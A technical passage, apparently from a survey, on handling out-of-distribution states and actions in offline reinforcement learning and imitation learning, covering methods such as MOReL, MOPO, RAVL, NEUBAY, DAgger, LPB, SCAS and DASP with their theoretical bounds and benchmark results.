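Earlier theory for this kind of learning assumed concentrability. Let μ(s, a) be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and let ν(s, a) be any distribution that a policy could produce at some step, even if the policy changes over time. Concentrability requires that ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) ≤ C for some constant C, for every such ν and every pair. The error bounds grow with C.

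The weakness is that C must cover "every such policy", including bad ones. Suppose a problem has one decision with two actions, and the behaviour policy took the bad action 0.1% of the time. A policy that always takes the bad action makes C at least 1,000, and C is infinite if the data never include that action. Yet the data contain plenty of evidence about the good action, which is all a learner needs.

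Liu and colleagues drop the assumption and compare the learned policy only with policies that seldom visit state-action pairs the filter rejects. C then becomes U/b, where U is the highest density that any policy can give a pair at any step. With finitely many states and actions, U is at most 1, so a threshold of b = 0.001 gives a C of at most 1,000. The designer sets C by choosing b, without assuming anything about bad policies.

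Their main theorem has several terms for imperfect function approximation and unfinished training. Without those terms, and if some optimal policy has at most a probability ε of visiting pairs with density 2b or less, the learned policy falls short of the optimal return by at most the order of

[C × √(ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n) + C × ε_μ + ε] × V_max/(1 − γ)³

Here n is the number of records, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and ε_μ is the error in the density estimate. The bound fails with probability at most 3δ. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, and the third depends on how often good behaviour requires rare state-action pairs. If no optimal policy is well covered by the data, a similar bound compares the learned policy with the best well-covered policy.

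The second term shows how much the method relies on its density estimate. With C = 1,000, an estimation error of 0.001 makes this term equal to 1, so the bound exceeds the whole range of possible values. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million, so the bound is too loose to be numerically useful in practice. The theorem still shows that lowering the threshold b admits more policies to the comparison but raises C, which multiplies the errors from limited data and from the density estimate.

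### Where action limits fail and the filter succeeds

Liu and colleagues built two small decision problems to test the argument, and ran each algorithm 100 times at each of several dataset sizes. They set b to 10/n, so the filter required a state-action pair to appear at least ten times in the dataset.

SPIBB, an algorithm that follows the behaviour policy on rarely visited state-action pairs and tries to improve on it elsewhere, has trouble with a problem that lasts two steps. It avoids this trouble if it knows the behaviour policy, but here it had to estimate the policy from the same few records. The earlier algorithms initially did worse as datasets grew, because small datasets contained none of the rare events and larger ones contained just enough to produce misleading estimates. Only very large datasets corrected these estimates.

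The other problem is a ten-step "combination lock" with two actions. Algorithms that filter by action probability, as BCQ and BEAR do in their simplest forms, backed up values from rarely visited states and often missed the best policy. MBS found the best policy in both problems. Liu and colleagues designed the problems to expose this weakness, so the results show that it exists but not how common it is.

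Their experiment on the simulated hopping robot compares BCQ, which already limits actions, with a version that also rejects the 2% of states that are least likely under a variational autoencoder. The data came from a noisy expert, as in BCQ's own test. Plain BCQ reached a good policy and then lost it as training continued, while the version with the state filter kept its performance. Because only the filter differed, this is better evidence for state filtering than a comparison of unrelated algorithms, although it covers one task and five training runs.

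On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, Liu and colleagues varied how often the behaviour policy acted at random, from 10% to 90% of the time. MBS was the only algorithm tested that outperformed both behavioural cloning and unfiltered Q-iteration at every level. The scores use the best of several thresholds for each filtering method. The best threshold, b, was larger when the behaviour policy was less random, which fits the idea that narrow data require more caution.

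For continuous states, Liu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold b at a percentile of the estimated densities. They also suggest checking, after training, how often the learned policy's actions pass the filter on recorded states. If few pass, the threshold is too high and the designer should retrain with a lower one.

### MOReL: unfamiliar pairs end the trajectory

MBS takes its next states from the recorded data. A learned dynamics model can also generate imagined trajectories, called rollouts, that reach states absent from the data. Rollouts give a policy more experience to learn from, but also more model errors to exploit.

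*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the model's next-state probabilities lie within a total variation distance α of the true ones, and unknown otherwise, even if the model happens to be accurate there. Measuring this distance requires the true dynamics, so the practical algorithm instead trains several models of the same system (an ensemble) and marks a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

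The algorithm then trains a policy in an altered version of the model. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT. The policy can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, HALT has a value of −100. If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1, no real state can have a lower value. The backup carries this value to earlier steps, so the policy learns to avoid paths to unknown pairs. MBS works similarly, since the proof of its main theorem treats a rejected pair as a move into a permanent state with zero reward.

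Kidambi and colleagues prove that the altered model is a safe guide. With κ equal to the maximum reward R_max, every policy satisfies

true return ≥ return in the altered model − 2R_max × D₀/(1 − γ) − 2γR_max × α/(1 − γ)²

D₀ is the distance between the true and estimated distributions of starting states. If the estimated distribution is accurate and the model is accurate on the known pairs, a policy can't do much worse in reality than in the altered model. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate on unknown pairs.

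The price appears in a second bound, on how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one. Besides errors in the model and in training, this bound contains the term

2R_max/(1 − γ) × the average of γ^T

where T is the number of steps before the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the term is about 73 if that happens at step 100 and about 1.3 if it happens at step 500. More data of the same kind reduce the other errors, but this term remains if the optimal policy needs actions or states that the behaviour policy never produced.

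Like Kumar and colleagues, Kidambi and colleagues think that limiting the states a policy visits restricts it less than limiting its actions. In the original tests of Kidambi and colleagues' algorithm, MOReL, it had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of environment and dataset, while the best earlier algorithm led in 5.

Newer algorithms have replaced MOReL in benchmark comparisons, but researchers still use its construction. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward and whose set of known state-action pairs is easier to construct. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its method of cutting off rollouts is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model where the final state is worth zero instead of carrying a large negative reward.

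### MOPO: unfamiliar pairs cost reward

*MOPO* keeps the trajectory going and charges for uncertainty. Its policy trains on a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error at that pair and λ sets the price.

The justification starts from an exact formula for the model's error in predicting a policy's return. For each state-action pair (s, a), let G be the average true value of the next state under the model minus the same average under the real dynamics. The predicted return minus the true return is γ times the discounted sum of G over the pairs that the policy visits in the model. Since G depends on the unknown true value function, *MOPO* replaces it with an upper bound, c × u(s, a). If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, c = r_max/(1 − γ) is large enough for the bound to hold.

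Setting λ = γc gives

true return ≥ predicted return − λ × the discounted sum of u

Training maximises the right-hand side, so it raises a lower bound on the true return. The learned policy's true return is therefore at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ times π's discounted sum of u. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers π's score and the model may also underestimate π's return. The behaviour policy usually visits pairs where u is small, so the learned policy should not be much worse and can be better.

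All this requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error at every state-action pair, which no algorithm can verify from a fixed dataset. The penalty is also large. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99 times the maximum reward, so an estimated error of 0.1 would incur a penalty of nearly ten times the maximum reward for one step. In practice, designers tune λ and use a rough measure for u.

*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original experiments tried only one such measure, the largest randomness that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state. Randomness in outcomes differs from ignorance about them, so a correct prediction that a transition is random can incur a large penalty, while a confident but wrong prediction can avoid one.

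MOPO's scores are now well below the best. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, list an average of 70.3 for MOPO over twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 83.6 for VIPO, the highest-scoring method. The twelve include three datasets of random behaviour, so these averages are not comparable with averages over the usual nine. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses MOPO's penalty, combining it with PPO, a common algorithm for training robot policies, to train controllers for real robots.

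### Forbidding a step and pricing it

MOReL in effect forbids unfamiliar steps, while MOPO only penalises them. *MOPO* points out that a penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. In MOReL, one unknown state-action pair ends the trajectory, even if the next state would have been familiar.

The drawback is the one in the three-action example, where a large enough overestimate outweighed the penalty but not the threshold.

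In MOPO's theory, this failure cannot occur, because a valid u makes the penalty at least as large as the model's overestimate. Practical estimates of u don't guarantee this. The choice between a penalty and a rule that excludes unknown state-action pairs therefore depends partly on how far the designer trusts the error estimate. A penalty requires estimating the size of the error, while a rule requires only a reliable way to tell known pairs from unknown ones.

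The distinction is less sharp in a value function, because HALT is itself a penalty. MOReL sets this penalty at the worst possible level. If it were milder, or the halted state had a value of zero, a policy facing enough negative rewards might choose to halt. The value function also averages over possible outcomes. If an action has a 1% probability of leading to HALT and the halted state is worth −100, this risk lowers the action's value by only about 1, and a slightly higher reward would justify it. A controller trained this way has learned to avoid unfamiliar state-action pairs, but nothing stops it from entering one when it runs. A hard density limit inside a planner, by contrast, checks each step during operation.

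### States at the edge of reach

MOPO's guarantee assumes that the policy trains on full-length rollouts. Practical versions use short rollouts, often of one to five steps, because model errors build up over a rollout. They start each rollout from a recorded state, add the imagined transitions to the recorded ones, and train the value function on both.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that short rollouts can themselves leave overestimated values uncorrected. When every rollout has k steps, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in exactly k steps but none can reach it sooner. Such a state can appear only at the end of a rollout. The backup for the final transition uses the state's value, but the algorithm never updates that value because no rollout continues from the state. Training the policy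 to maximise estimated value then steers it towards edge-of-reach states whose values are too high.

Backups carry these errors to earlier steps just as they carry penalties. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 at the end of a rollout adds about 9.6 to the value estimate four steps earlier, the same amount that a penalty of 10 would subtract.

To test whether model errors caused the poor performance, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. This reduces penalties on model uncertainty to zero. If model errors were the only problem, the results should have improved. The averages below come from their published scores on three datasets for each robot. MOBILE is a successor to MOPO that penalises disagreement between the ensemble's value estimates, and RAVL is Sims and colleagues' proposed remedy.

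| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's average score fell by over two thirds on Hopper and by over nine tenths on Walker2d. Sims and colleagues expect the same of every method whose only safeguard is a penalty on model uncertainty, because without the penalty they are all the same procedure.

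Other measurements support the same conclusion. Without a penalty, value estimates on a walking task grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step. The rewards in the learned model averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards, so errors in predicted rewards can't explain the growth.

In a simple two-dimensional world with ten-step rollouts, the same procedure failed even with the true dynamics. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up just 0.4% of the states in training, fixed it. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that incorrect values at those states caused the failure in this world.

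Reach-aware value learning (RAVL) trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each backup:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × the lowest of the N estimates of Q(s′, π(s′))

The value estimates tend to agree where training has updated them and disagree where it hasn't, so their minimum is especially low at edge-of-reach states. Like MOPO, RAVL uses a local test in the backup, but its penalty depends on whether the value function is reliable at a state-action pair, rather than whether the dynamics model is.

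With the usual learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over the twelve locomotion datasets and MOBILE averages 80.0, so RAVL is no improvement in ordinary use. But it has the advantage of still working as models improve. Sims and colleagues also suggest that MOPO's penalty works largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high at edge-of-reach states. They report correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and disagreement among RAVL's value functions, which are too weak to show that the two have the same effect.

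The RAVL paper acknowledges that models for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate, so value errors in states reached only at the end of rollouts may dominate there and matter less elsewhere. When RAVL was applied to tasks with camera images, keeping an uncertainty penalty improved the results. Someone with perfect dynamics could also reduce these value errors by running longer rollouts. The experiment with perfect dynamics shows that penalising model errors can fail to prevent value errors in such states, but it does not show that model errors are harmless.

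A penalty based on data density would not vanish under perfect dynamics, because it depends on the recorded data and not on the model's accuracy. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, use a penalty of this type in an algorithm called MoMo. A neural network gives each pair a familiarity M between 0 and 1, and the backup becomes

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × [Q(s′, a′) + log M(s′, a′)]

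A familiarity of 0.5 subtracts about 0.7 from the next value, and a familiarity of 0.01 subtracts about 4.6. One reason to use familiarity is that the scale of ensemble disagreement can vary greatly, even between similar tasks, which makes settings hard to transfer.

The network learns by contrasting recorded actions with random ones in recorded states, so its output is less reliable in states outside the dataset. MoMo therefore also stops any rollout that becomes too unfamiliar. MOReL sends such a rollout to a penalised state, whereas MoMo does not update the value of the last action. Ni and colleagues list an average score of 80.9 for MoMo on the twelve locomotion datasets, higher than MOPO's and slightly higher than MOBILE's.

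### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether a penalty is needed at all. Instead of "conservatism", their term for deliberate pessimism about what the data don't cover, they propose a Bayesian approach. It gives a probability to each model of the dynamics that the data leave plausible, and maximises the average return over those models. The policy uses the history of what has happened so far, so it can infer which model is right while it runs.

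A two-armed bandit, where a controller repeatedly chooses between two sources of reward, shows the appeal of the Bayesian controller. The recorded data cover only the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. A controller with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses the first arm, even if the second gives a reward far more often. The Bayesian controller tries the second arm briefly and then settles on the better one. This loses a little reward when the second arm is worse, but gains a lot when it is much better.

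Removing the penalty brings back the overestimation that it was there to control. Ni and colleagues build on the analysis by Sims and colleagues, but they deal with the value at the end of a rollout by pushing it further away. Over a rollout of H steps, the estimate of the current value is

the discounted sum of H predicted rewards + γ^H × the estimated value of the last state and action

At γ = 0.99, overestimating the last value by 100 raises a rollout's estimated return by about 95 after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512 steps. Long rollouts therefore rely less on the learned value and more on the model's predicted rewards. That helps only if the predictions stay accurate for the whole rollout.

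The resulting algorithm, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 dynamics models and uses a single model throughout each rollout. It normalises the models' internal signals, because without this the predicted states diverged after about ten steps in one test. It also stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. NEUBAY therefore still applies a single-step test of familiarity, but it uses the test to decide where to end a rollout and does not lower the value of unfamiliar state-action pairs.

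In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. As Ni and colleagues tightened the cutoff to stop rollouts sooner, the average score on the twelve locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 69.6, then 45.1, then 22.5. The value estimates in the failed runs were far too high. Long rollouts are therefore essential when there is no penalty.

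Ni and colleagues also put the penalty back and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The columns give the average score for each penalty size.

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets with non-zero scores) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

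On average, small penalties made almost no difference on D4RL locomotion, and large ones hurt performance on all three benchmarks. But scores on some datasets improved greatly. On medium-quality Hopper data, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size differed between datasets, and finding it required testing the trained policies in the real environment.

NEUBAY is competitive with other algorithms on D4RL locomotion, scoring 80.1 compared with VIPO's 83.6, but it is weaker elsewhere. It averages 64.7 on NeoRL, where the best method averages 73.3, and 28.8 across all six AntMaze datasets, where the best model-based method averages 64.9. It has the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, although only 3 of those gains are statistically significant.

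NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Penalties therefore seem least necessary when the data came from poor or varied behaviour. With narrow data, the models have little basis for long predictions, though penalties did not always help there either.

The case against conservatism also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the bandit, trying the worse arm wastes a turn and leaves the next choice unchanged, but a robot that falls or a patient who receives the wrong drug may not recover. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that allow the controller to adapt while it runs, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

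## Imitation learning: staying near demonstrations and returning to them

Behavioural cloning uses no reward or value function, so it cannot lower the value of a step that leads to an unfamiliar state. Researchers have proved bounds on how much performance a cloned policy can lose by drifting from the demonstrations, which differ sharply depending on their assumptions. Others have built controllers that detect drift or try to reverse it.

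### How small errors add up

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much reward a cloned policy can lose. They considered a task with H steps, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert visits, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step.

Before its first mistake, the policy acts exactly as the expert would, so it stays in states the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. That mistake may lead to a state no demonstrator visited, and at worst the policy earns nothing from then on, which costs H − t + 1. Adding up the steps gives

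expected loss ≤ ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε × H(H + 1)/2

With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is about 5 for a 100-step task, or 5% of the available reward. For a 1,000-step task it is about 500, or half the reward. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer task has more steps at which to make the first mistake and more reward to lose afterwards. Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state problem where the loss actually grows this way, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

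### Labelling the learner's own states

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects data in the states that the learner reaches. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels each state with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds the labelled states to the data, retrains the policy and repeats.

The error rate ε now refers to the learner's own states, which allows a better bound. Imagine a controller that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert afterwards, and compare it with one that hands over to the expert a step earlier. The two differ only in who acts at step t. The learner's action at that step is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong action costs at most μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. Getting from the expert acting throughout to the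 learner acting throughout takes H such changes, so

expected loss ≤ μ × ε × H

If a single mistake adds at most 5 to the total loss, an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 5 instead of 500. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, μ can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic in H again. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on whether the learner can recover from mistakes. DAgger also requires an expert who can label new states during training, which can be expensive or impossible.

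### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

Foster and colleagues argue that much of the gap between cloning and DAgger comes from the way earlier researchers analysed cloning. They study cloning that minimises the log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over the recorded actions, which is already common in practice. If the expert is deterministic and n is the number of demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ

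expected loss ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon affects the bound only through these two quantities. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, R stays at 1 however long the task is. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H.

The proof compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. A short calculation shows the idea for deterministic policies. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the expert on at least one step in 2% of the expert's trajectories. The chance that it agrees with all of 1,000 demonstrations is 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them fits all the data is below 0.2%. The calculation is the same whether trajectories have 100 steps or 10,000.

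If a policy agrees with the expert at every step of a trajectory, it also produces that trajectory when it runs. The share of trajectories containing a disagreement is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert generates them, and the learner can lose at most R on each of its own trajectories that contains one.

The guarantee requires the candidates to include the expert's policy. If even the best candidate makes mistakes at some fixed rate, a bound for ordinary cloning again multiplies that rate by both R and H. The guarantee also requires the policy to be the same at every step, or at least to share most of its parameters between steps. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows with the horizon, so the quadratic penalty can return and DAgger can regain its advantage. For experts who act randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the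 horizon.

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards put on the same scale, the loss did not noticeably increase with task length. It did increase with length on a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. In every test, the learner used the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed when a person demonstrates a task to a robot.

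### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A learned steering angle almost never exactly matches the expert's. If any difference counts as a mistake, the learner disagrees with the expert on practically every trajectory, and the argument above gives no better bound on its loss than the whole reward. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with learning a smooth curve from n exact samples. The average error can fall to about 1/n, but the expected rate of exact mismatches is still 100%.

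They then show that small differences in continuous actions can grow exponentially. The systems in their main theorem look easy to control. Their dynamics are smooth, and the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially, both when the expert acts and when nobody does. An algorithm can learn the expert's actions with an average error of the order of ε_n, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Yet for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, some system in the family makes the expected loss at least

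C × the smaller of 1.05^H × ε_n and 1/(ML²)

where C is a constant, and L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's average action can change between states. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200, so the loss can reach its cap even when the training error is tiny. A policy is simple if it depends smoothly on the current state alone and any random noise it adds is the same in every state.

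The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations for the learner to tell which system it faces. Taking no action would keep either system stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Whatever simple policy the learner chooses, its errors grow in one of the systems.

Limiting how far actions may differ from the expert's in demonstrated states would not prevent this, because the learned actions are already close to the expert's there.

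| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What training can make small | Share of trajectories with any wrong action | Average distance from the expert's actions |
| Learned policy | From a set that includes the expert's policy and does not grow with the horizon | Smooth, based only on the current state, with the same noise everywhere |
| Dynamics | Any | Unknown to the learner, but stable |
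| Expected loss with a deterministic expert | At most linear in the horizon | Exponential in the horizon up to a cap, in the worst case |

The two results are compatible because each assumes the learner can achieve a different kind of accuracy. The simulated walking robot also has continuous actions, so continuous actions alone do not make exponential growth inevitable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some problems are this hard but do not estimate how common they are.

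They also find that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies can help too. On their hard example, the errors of ordinary cloning grew much larger over time, while a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise in small steps, did better. Carrying out four or eight actions at a time without feedback improved the results further. But if the dynamics are unstable, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in the errors.

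### Checking each state for familiarity

A controller can check, while it runs, whether it has drifted from its training data. Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy did this in 2017 for a robot vehicle that used a neural network to predict collisions from camera images. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the collision predictor's training images. When the autoencoder reconstructs a new image poorly, the image is unlike the training data, and the vehicle switches from its learned predictions to a cautious, hand-designed behaviour.

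This test is applied only to the current image, not to predicted future ones. It works well for a vehicle that can slow down when it reaches an unfamiliar corridor, but it offers less protection if the vehicle is already going too fast to stop when the first unfamiliar image arrives.

Random expert distillation, which Ruohan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns familiarity into a reward. It starts with a neural network f whose weights are random and fixed, and trains a second network f̂ to copy its output on the expert's state-action pairs. The second network learns to match the first on those pairs but usually not elsewhere, so the reward

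r(s, a) = exp(−σ × ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²)

is high for familiar pairs. With σ = 1, a squared difference of 0.1 earns about 0.90 and a squared difference of 3 earns about 0.05. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to collect as much of this reward as possible.

Disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL), published by Kianté Brantley, Wen Sun and Mikael Henaff in 2020, uses an ensemble of cloned policies instead. The policies tend to agree in demonstrated states and disagree elsewhere. DRIL gives a penalty of +1 when their disagreement is above a threshold and −1 when it is below, and trains a policy to minimise the total penalty while continuing to imitate the demonstrations.

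Both signals depend only on the current state and action, but reinforcement learning adds them up over the whole trajectory, as it does with MOPO's penalties. This requires the learner to practise in the environment or a simulator, but the expert doesn't need to help further.

A familiarity reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. If the expert pauses at a loading bay before moving off, a policy that stays there forever can collect a high reward at every step.

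### Steering back towards the demonstrations

Sun and Song (2025) argue in *Latent Policy Barrier* that a controller should steer back toward the demonstrations when it drifts from them. They also argue that a single dataset cannot easily serve both imitation and recovery, because precise imitation benefits from consistent, high-quality demonstrations, while learning to recover requires varied data that often include poor actions. Latent Policy Barrier (LPB) therefore uses a separate model for each task.

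A diffusion policy learns only from the expert demonstrations. A dynamics model learns from the demonstrations and from recordings of the policy's own runs, many from early in training, when the policy still makes many mistakes. These recordings need no corrections or success labels.

While the robot runs, LPB encodes its current camera image as a vector z and measures the squared distance to the nearest vector from the demonstrations:

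δ(z) = ‖z − nearest expert vector‖²

If δ is below a threshold, the robot carries out the policy's actions unchanged. Otherwise, LPB uses the dynamics model to predict where the proposed actions will lead, and adjusts them to reduce δ at the predicted state. It usually makes these adjustments during the last ten of the policy's 100 noise-removal steps, so the adjusted actions stay close to a sequence the policy might have produced.

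The dynamics model predicts the state at the end of the proposed action sequence, which is 16 steps ahead in one real-robot task and 32 in the other. LPB doesn't score the states in between. It also looks ahead only when the current state is unfamiliar, so it doesn't check whether an action from a familiar state will lead to an unfamiliar one. In-distribution barrier functions, a related but stricter method, are designed to keep future states within the data distribution as well.

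The table shows success rates on simulated tasks. The middle method retrains the policy on the demonstrations plus its own successful runs.

| Task | Cloning | Cloning with successful runs added | LPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 71% | 75% |

All the benchmarks except Libero-10 used only 20% of the available demonstrations. LPB's advantage on Tool Hang narrowed as Sun and Song added demonstrations. When a real robot had to thread a belt around two pulleys, LPB succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts, compared with 55% for cloning. On a cup-and-saucer task, LPB did about as well as cloning when the starting positions were familiar, and much better when the camera initially saw neither object.

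Sun and Song also tried optimising the actions directly, without the policy's denoising process to keep them plausible. Success fell from 85% to 73% on Transport and from 39% to 26% on Tool Hang. They attribute the drop to actions unfamiliar to both the policy and the dynamics model. Steering towards familiar states can therefore cause model exploitation too.

The choice of threshold also matters. LPB makes too few corrections if the threshold is too high, but setting it too low can leave the robot stuck, as happened when it tried to insert a hook into its base. Sun and Song say that LPB corrects only short-term, local deviations, and suggest planning over longer horizons for larger ones.

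### Correcting the next state in offline reinforcement learning

Similarly, offline reinforcement learning usually gives the policy no guidance in states outside the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCAS, a method that trains the policy before deployment to return from such states.

The algorithm takes a recorded transition from s to s′ and adds random noise to s, which gives a nearby state ŝ. A dynamics model M then predicts where the policy's action would lead from ŝ. Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the recorded next state, with a weight that depends on their estimated values V:

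exp(α × [V(s′) − V(s)]) × ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

At α = 1, a transition that raises the value by 2 counts about 55 times as much as one that lowers it by 2. The policy therefore learns to favor returning to good recorded states over poor ones. This matters because a dataset can contain many states that the policy should avoid. SCAS performed much worse with α = 0, which treats all recorded states equally, but a very large α also hurt performance.

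Using the same settings for every dataset, SCAS averages 85.0 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets and 68.5 on AntMaze, compared with 85.9 and 59.9 for SPOT. When Mao, Wang and colleagues added noise to the actions during testing, SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC and two other methods at each noise level, and its performance fell less.

Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SCAS trains the policy to reach particular recorded states when any well-covered state would do. Their method, density-aware safety perception (DASP), rewards the policy for actions whose predicted next state has a high density:

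Q(s, π(s)) + α × the clipped log-density of the state predicted from ŝ and π(ŝ)

The clipping stops the reward from growing once the predicted state is familiar enough, so the policy gets no extra reward for reaching the most common states. A single variational model predicts the next state and estimates its density. Jiang and colleagues also criticise SCAS for relying on a learned dynamics model, but DASP needs a learned prediction of the next state too.

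The correction terms in SCAS and DASP consider only the next state. The value estimates account for later rewards, but neither method includes its correction term in the Bellman backup. An action that leads to a familiar next state and an unfamiliar one two steps later therefore incurs no correction penalty for the unfamiliar state.

DASP averages 101.0 on the nine locomotion datasets, well above SCAS, but its AntMaze average of 68.6 is practically the same as that of SCAS. Tuning the weight α does not explain the difference in locomotion, because DASP scored higher than SCAS at every weight tested from 0.01 to 10 on the medium-quality datasets for all three robots. But the methods differ in other ways, so the scores do not isolate the benefit of using density.

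A more direct test of recovery used simulated forces to push the robots into states outside the data. The averages below come from the published scores for three robots trained on medium-quality data. RORL smooths its policy and value estimates around recorded states, while the other three methods train the policy to return to familiar states.

| Method | No push | Slight push | Moderate push | Large push |
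|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 91.3 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| SDC | 73.2 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 58.3 |
| OSR-10 | 91.5 | 84.2 | 81.7 | 78.0 |
| DASP | 95.9 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 77.7 |

RORL and OSR-10 had equal scores at the start, but OSR-10 was about 15 points ahead after large pushes. This suggests that training a policy to return to familiar states helps. Using density has no clear advantage here, since OSR-10 does as well as DASP by learning which actions connect one recorded state to the next. The test did not include SCAS.

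### Familiar states without progress

A robot can also fail without leaving familiar states. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but instead opened the top drawer and put a bowl inside, which was another task in the same set. Every step was normal for that robot, so a test of familiarity might have found nothing wrong.

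Their system measures progress instead of familiarity. It learns a value V from recorded successes and failures of the existing policy:

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × the smaller of l(s) and V(s′)

where l is −1 when the task is complete and +1 otherwise. The backup carries each success to the steps before it. At γ = 0.99, a state ten steps before success has a value of about −0.79, a state 200 steps before success has a value of about 0.73, and a state from which the policy always fails has a value of 1. When the value stays too high, a planner searches a learned dynamics model for a short sequence of actions that lowers it. The planner carries out the first few actions and then returns control to the original policy.

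In the simulated tests, the planner predicts ten steps ahead. V accounts for later steps by estimating whether the original policy can finish the task from each predicted state. LPB, by contrast, only requires the predicted state to resemble a demonstration.

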